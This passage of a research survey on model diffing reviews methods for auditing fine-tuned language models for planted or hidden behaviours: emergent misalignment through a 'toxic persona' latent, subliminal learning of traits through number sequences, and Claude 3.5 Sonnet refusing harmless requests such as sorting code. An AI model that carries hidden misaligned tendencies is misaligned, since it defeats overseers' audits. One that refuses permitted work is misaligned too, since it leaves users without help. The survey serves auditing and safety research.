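A list of tokens rarely contains a complete fact. Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) present in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generates whole passages instead. It also needs only the output probabilities of the two models, and it has three components:

- **No chat format.** The method leaves out the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, so the fine-tuned model simply continues a text instead of acting as an assistant.
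- **Nearly empty openings.** Each text starts with nothing at all or with "The", "In", "A" or "It". These openings don't suggest a topic, so the fine-tuning has more influence on what follows.
- **Amplification.** At every step, the method chooses the next token using new scores:

new score = (1 + β) × log(fine-tuned probability) − β × log(base probability)

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. With β at its default of 1, the probability of "cake" in the example above rises from 9.0% to 42.2%, the same as that of "first". Because amplification could also make nonsensical tokens likely, a filter removes any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's. "Cake" passes because 9.0% is more than a tenth of the top token's 66.5%.

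The method generates ten texts from each of the five openings, and a language model summarises all 50. Brzozowski and colleagues tested it on five sets of false facts in four models, using a stricter grading scale on which a 4 requires at least two specific facts, such as names or numbers. The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 combinations of model and fact set. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.4 on the same scale and took about 170 times as long on the smaller models. The paper reports 19 wins for the new method, but its table shows that one of these was a tie, which leaves 18.

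The researchers also varied the amplification and the filter for two of the models, which makes it possible to see where the success comes from:

| Average grade | Gemma, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| No amplification, best filter setting | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Default settings | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Best settings | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Amplification helps, particularly for the larger model. But even without it, sampling from the fine-tuned model did better than the Activation Difference Lens in both cases, even though it needs neither the base model nor any activations. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the agents without activation data could only chat with the models, so their 39% success rate probably understates what an investigator can learn from outputs.

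The texts in all five sets also mentioned a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had planted on purpose. She was a baking researcher in one set and a chemist studying Roman concrete in another. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and reused the character. In four of the sets, she appears in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the generated texts. But in the cake-baking set, she appears in only 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the texts. An auditor therefore can't infer how common something was in the training data from how often this method produces it.

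Brzozowski and colleagues also tested ten models fine-tuned on existing data sets for causal and temporal reasoning. Their method scored an average of 4 or higher on nine of them, though it often missed that the training data included written-out reasoning steps. The Activation Difference Lens never averaged above 2. These data sets are more realistic than invented documents about cakes, but the fine-tuning was still narrow.

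Neither output-based method works through a service that returns only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Diff Mining also requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

### A crosscoder for small differences

Ordinary crosscoders do poorly on narrow fine-tuning because they favour shared latents, which leaves little capacity to represent a rare new behaviour. To correct this, *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a penalty for errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and excludes them from that reconstruction, so the other latents have to account for the difference.

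The training data include each model's answers to random prompts, and both models are run on all of these answers. This makes differences in behaviour easier to see, even if the researchers don't know the topic. By default, the researchers also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, but they report that leaving it out did not substantially change the results.

For each of ten model organisms, the researchers examined the three latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. A method succeeded if steering with one of these latents and reading the text that most activated it both pointed to the planted behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten organisms, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four for a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents. Steering the base model with the cake-baking latent made it endorse preheating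 the oven to 450°F, which it normally rejected.

The weakest result was on the model that prefers cats. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts and worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals. Of the two methods, the Activation Difference Lens scored higher on this model, and they did about equally well on the other kinds of model.

A method designed to find differences might produce false ones, so the researchers also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the latents outside the shared group had ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, very close to the 0.5 that marks a latent as shared. The dedicated crosscoder had not been checked this way. However, the check is easy to pass, because identical copies have identical activations, so there is no difference to reconstruct. A harder check would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on varied, harmless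 data, where the activations differ but there is no hidden behaviour.

### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Model comparison has also helped explain a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a user who needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o started with freelance work, while a version trained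 on wrong advice about car maintenance started with robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on GPT-4o's activations for text from the model's original training data. The comparison had four steps:

1. Measure each latent's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
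2. Keep the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these and keep the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
4. Examine the text that activates each of the ten.

The most effective latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chat data, it activated most on prompts that tell the model to act as a character without rules. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

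Training a model on wrong car maintenance advice could affect its answers about money, plausibly because the training makes it more likely to write like a villain, and a villain would behave badly on any subject. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers.

The third step selects latents that can cause misalignment, so finding that the final ten can do so isn't independent evidence. Stronger evidence is that the same latents also suppressed misalignment in models trained on different subjects, and that the persona latent's activation distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. In some cases, that activation rose before the models' sampled answers showed any misalignment. But the researchers already knew what behaviour they wanted to explain and used questions likely to elicit it. The study doesn't show that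 the comparison would have revealed emergent misalignment if nobody had noticed the bad answers.

The persona is also only part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. Restoring some of them made misaligned models behave better, but suppressing them in the original model often caused little misalignment. *Delta-Crosscoder* likewise found a second latent in its bad-advice models, which controlled whether a model refused requests.

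*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses similar comparisons to trace misalignment to training data. As a useful control, it tries to cancel out changes that come only from training on a particular subject. But the researchers then choose features by hand, favouring those with descriptions such as toxic or manipulative language, so the choice partly reflects what they expected to find.

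The misalignment was easy to reverse, whatever its exact mechanism. After further training on just 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code no longer gave misaligned answers.

### Traits that spread through unrelated data

A person who reads training data full of wrong advice can see that something is off, but the data that produced the model that prefers cats contained no visible clue. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for cats, then trained a student model on number sequences the teacher had written. The student also came to prefer cats, although the sequences didn't mention animals. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

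The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. In a toy example, a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its preference for cats is u, and the number it writes is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises u to 1, so the number the teacher writes also becomes 1.

The student starts as a copy of the original model and is trained only to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for cats.

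If the student instead starts from a different model, where the number is v − u, the same training raises v to 0.5 and lowers u to −0.5, so the student's preference for cats falls. A shared starting point matters because a given change in the weights then has the same effects in both models, on the numbers and on the preference for cats.

The data never mentions cats, so filtering out such mentions would not prevent this. Comparing the student with its base model can still reveal the preference, as results from Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens show. The evidence is thin, though, because all these tests used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Minder and colleagues chose it because it was the only publicly available model that reliably showed the preference it had been trained for.

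### How much depends on the training method

Most of these successes involved models that researchers had fine-tuned directly on documents or conversations about the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same behaviour is equally easy to find when a model acquires it in other ways.

They used three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking, preferring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They trained these into two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, using three types of data:

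- invented documents that describe or imply the behaviour;
- conversations that demonstrate it;
- pairs of answers, from which the model learns to favour the one that shows the behaviour (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

The researchers used each type with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In a seventh method, meant to be more realistic, they worked the behaviour into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used to turn it into an assistant. The seven methods produced 61 models. The researchers also trained 96 student models on the answers of teacher models that already had a behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning.

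A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models within each group showed it about equally often. Nearly all the directly trained models were within six percentage points of the reference model for their group.

They then tried four ways of finding the behaviour from the models' activations. The main one used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often they identified the behaviour:

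| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Learning from a teacher, all students | 16.3% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

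The oracles were about 2.5 times as successful on directly trained models as on students. The researchers suggest that direct fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace because its data are written in an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, which don't have that style. If this is right, some of the earlier successes may have come from detecting the style of the training data along with the behaviour.

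No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to detect. The ranking changed with the behaviour, the base model and the detection method. Detection also depended on how the researchers had produced the training data, even when the training method and the strength of the behaviour were the same. Chance had a smaller effect, since shuffling the training data for the baking models made little difference.

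Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracles' success rate in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who found that small amounts of unrelated data made detection much harder. One likely reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas some of the models in the earlier study had also learned the false facts less well. The two studies also relied mainly on different detection methods.

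The figures come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, so they don't show how often an auditor would find deception in a large model. Comparing with a base model generally helped, but an auditor may not have one. The study also didn't test Diff Mining, Contrastive Decoding Diffing or Delta-Crosscoder. A student gives answers much like its teacher's, so distillation may do less harm to methods that use output probabilities than to methods that use activations. Szablewski and colleagues have published all their models, so other researchers can test this.

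## Comparing language models by their answers alone

Most people who want to compare two language models can only send prompts and read the replies. They can't use crosscoders or Diff Mining, but the replies are often enough to tell models apart. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), a tool called LLMmap distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy from their answers to eight specially written queries. But people can identify a model this way without learning how it behaves. A bank that is about to replace its customer service model wants a description of how the new one differs, such as "the new model recommends loans more readily".

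Text-only model diffing produces such descriptions in three steps:

1. Send the same prompts to both models and save the answers.
2. Propose differences in plain language, usually by having another language model read the answers.
3. Test each proposal on answers to new prompts, usually with a language model as the judge.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this procedure and compared the differences it found with those human annotators had noticed. The third step is essential because a language model may list things that aren't there, as Astra did in the stroke audits.

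### Testing one proposal, or a hundred

Suppose the proposal is that model A ends its answers with a question more often than model B. The investigator collects 200 new answers from each model and finds the habit in 60 of A's (30%) and 30 of B's (15%). The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.08

or about 7 to 23 points. If the two models had the habit equally often, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 3,000 tries.

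The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same 200 prompts, comparing their answers prompt by prompt usually gives a narrower interval. For example, if A showed the habit on all 30 prompts where B did, the interval would be 10 to 20 points.

This is good evidence if the investigator tests only one proposal. But if she tests 100 false proposals and accepts any whose gap would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, she should expect to accept about five. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of proposals, which lowers it to 0.05%. The gap of 60 against 30 still passes, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.03% of the time. For a gap of 50 against 30, the probability is about 1.2%, so it would pass if she tested one proposal but not if she tested 100.

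This remedy is strict because it is meant to prevent even one false acceptance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false proposals among those accepted. It ranks the proposals from lowest to highest probability and accepts the first k if the kth has a probability of at most k × 5% / 100. A proposal accepted alone must still have a probability of 0.05% or less, but ten can be accepted together if each has a probability of 0.5% or less.

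False discoveries are common without such a test. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as which dishes it writes longer recipes for in French than in English. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For methods that relied on the searching model's own judgement, the false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%.

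They reduced it to around their target of 10% by reserving half the queries for a statistical test. With the same total number of queries, they made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by letting the number of proposals depend on what the search finds. It measures evidence by the winnings from a bet. An investigator stakes one dollar against the claim that there is no pattern, under rules that give her no expected profit if the claim is true. Her winnings carry over from one round of queries to the next, so she can drop weak proposals early and spend more queries on promising ones. To keep the guarantee, DISCO restricts the information from earlier answers that the search can use to choose the next proposal to test.

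### Reading the answers or counting latents

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of proposing differences, using three pairs of models:

- Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment.
- Gemma 2 9B and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman.
- The stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, which had no known list of differences.

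Each model answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the direct method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers to a prompt and lists how they differ. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, and a program clusters the statements by meaning, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" go in the same cluster. Gemini then summarises each cluster as one proposal, which the program assigns to the model that most of the statements named. If fewer than 65% of the statements named that model, the program discards the cluster.

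*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents the rival method. It passes both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which latents of a sparse autoencoder become active on each answer. The latents whose frequencies differ most between the two models become candidate differences, which Gemini describes in sentences. Because the latents come from Llama, the method works even when the compared models are closed.

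Kempf and colleagues scored the proposals on five measures. For the two main ones, they had Gemini judge the models' answers to 500 new prompts. Gemini received both answers in random order, without the models' names, and selected the one that fitted the proposal better, or neither.

frequency = (prompts where the judge chose an answer) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where it chose the predicted model) / (prompts where it chose an answer)

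Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the judge confirms on the original answers, so a low rate means a method often makes proposals that its own data don't support. The other two measures are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Interestingness is how valuable it would be to know about the difference if it were real. Abstraction level runs from single words and symbols to broad tendencies, such as how a model handles uncertainty.

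Jiang and colleagues used a single score, which amounts to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. An auditor would probably care much more about the first if the behaviour were dangerous.

The table shows some of the proposals in shortened form. Each describes something that the fine-tuned model or the preview does more than the model it is compared with.

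| Pair | Method | Proposal | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Direct | Gives unethical or dangerous advice | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | Direct | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | Latents | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Gemma | Direct | States false information confidently | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
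| Gemini | Direct | Organises information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | Latents | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice in Qwen but missed the assumption about gender in Gemma. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two perform about equally well, except that the direct method describes behaviour more abstractly. Its average abstraction level was between 3.8 and 4.3 across the three pairs, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the latents, and its acceptance rate was generally higher.

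The two methods performed about equally well overall, but they differed on the Gemini pair, the only realistic update in the study. There, average accuracy was 63% for the direct method, which is not far above guessing, and 72% for the latents. On the fine-tuned models, both methods averaged above 87%.

Some individual results are also weaker than they look. One latent-based proposal was that the fine-tuned Qwen model refers back with pronouns more often and promotes aggressive growth strategies. Its accuracy of 82.4% and frequency of 3.4% correspond to 14 correct choices out of 17. Guessing would give a result at least this lopsided about 1.3% of the time. The latent method generated 40 proposals per pair, so the strict threshold would be 0.125%, which this proposal would not meet.

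The most reliable findings are the ones the researchers confirmed by counting. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. In the Gemini preview, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Jiang and colleagues had judged latents more favourably. In their tests, latents revealed larger differences than language models did, and using language models alone took two to eight times as many tokens. They found, for instance, that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. The two groups may disagree partly because Jiang and colleagues ranked methods by the combined score, and partly because Kempf and colleagues built a stronger direct method. The token savings are still a good reason to use latents when comparing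 many models, because the program labels each answer once and can reuse the labels, whereas a language model has to read the answers again for every comparison.

### Value conflicts across twelve models

Good models often give similar answers to ordinary prompts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote prompts designed to make them disagree. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models turned the pairs into requests that no answer could satisfy completely. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats, so following the instructions conflicts with the interests of the business. The models also wrote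 two versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one value. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, over 410,000 requests remained.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then matched each actual answer to the scale. The disagreement score is

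disagreement = the larger of the two values' standard deviations across models

A score of 1.5 or more counted as high. If six models' answers score 5 on a value and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, it is only about 0.8, so the measure detects a split between groups better than a single outlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted outliers separately, defining them as answers at least four points away from those of at least nine other models.

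More than 70,000 requests produced high disagreement across the models. On these, the developers' models tended to express different values:

| Developer | Values its models expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |
| Google and xAI | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

Other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, didn't distinguish one developer's models from another's, although individual models differed by a factor of up to 4.5. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 complied with requests that most models resisted, and told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests that most models treated as harmless. It was one of three Claude models that wouldn't simply give a user code for sorting a list,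 because the user had said it was for an assignment.

The researchers tested five models each from Anthropic and OpenAI but only one each from Google and xAI, so the patterns for Google and xAI may not hold for their other models. They chose these requests because the models disagreed on them, so the results don't measure how often the differences appear in everyday use. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

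### The choice of prompts

Kempf and colleagues checked why both methods had missed the gender assumption in Gemma and found that the text the methods received barely showed it. The fine-tuned model showed the assumption on questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of the fine-tuned model's answers assumed a female user, about the same share as for the original model.

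In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama 2 model with a copy trained to forget Harry Potter, and whether they found side effects depended on the prompts. They tested each proposed difference by giving a language model one new answer at a time and having it rate which of the two models the answer fitted better, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts that ask the model to continue a text about a named subject, about 10 of 50 passed, and these showed that the copy gave vaguer and less accurate answers.

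The same method recovered all 36 personas that the researchers had planted in a Gemini model through its instructions. The test was lenient because a persona counted as recovered if any one of up to 35 proposals described it. A more surprising result came from a Llama 3 model in which they had edited ten facts, including one about Albania's capital, Tirana. The edited model often turned biographies of entertainers into stories about politicians, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union.

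Real updates can also change behaviour on a narrow kind of prompt. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the test functions from Rust files they had to complete, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. A random sample of chat prompts would probably contain few or no such files, so a company comparing two models should add prompts from its own work to any general collection.

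### Language models as judges

Random mistakes by the judge mostly make differences between models look smaller. If the judge misses a quarter of the cases in the example of 60 and 30 answers, it will count about 45 and 22, and the gap will shrink from 15 points to 11. Mistakes that depend on the model are worse because they can create a false difference. If the judge tends to see caution in long answers and model A writes longer ones, A will seem more cautious even if it isn't. Collecting more answers won't correct this error, but it will make the investigator more confident in the wrong result.

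The judge in the study by Kempf and colleagues was inconsistent even on nearly identical text. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user.

Judges can also apply different standards. Zhang and colleagues had three language models check whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48% of answers as non-compliant, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked about 36%. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was only 0.42. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models broke the rules 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to find a violation, but 49.4% of the time if one judge was enough. The researchers plausibly attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous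 rules, but the headline violation rate depends heavily on how they combined the judges' verdicts.

The judge, Claude 4 Opus, may also favour Claude models, which made up five of the twelve compared. It wrote the scales for the value conflicts, scored the answers and named the values in them. Repeating the scoring with a judge from another developer would show whether the pattern of values stays the same.

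The ratings of interestingness have a similar weakness. The three raters gave an average of 2.67 to the statement that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives dangerous advice. They gave 4.33 to the claim that it uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm, although they were instructed not to reward writing style. The first statement is surely more useful to an auditor.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

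An investigator needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000, by the same sampling formula as for testing automata. But one sighting doesn't establish a difference between two models. Suppose the behaviour appears only in model A's answers and the investigator is testing 100 proposals at the strict threshold of 0.05%. If both models were equally prone to the behaviour, each sighting would be as likely to come from A as from B, and the probability that all n came from the same model would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That probability first falls below 0.05% at 12 sightings, which would take about 12,000 answers from each model. The direct method would also need enough sightings to form a cluster before it proposed the difference.

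Prompts that make the behaviour more likely reduce these numbers quickly. If it appears in one in 20 answers to questions about debt, 240 such questions would produce it 12 times on average. But the investigator must either suspect beforehand that debt matters or search many subjects and correct for every one she tried.
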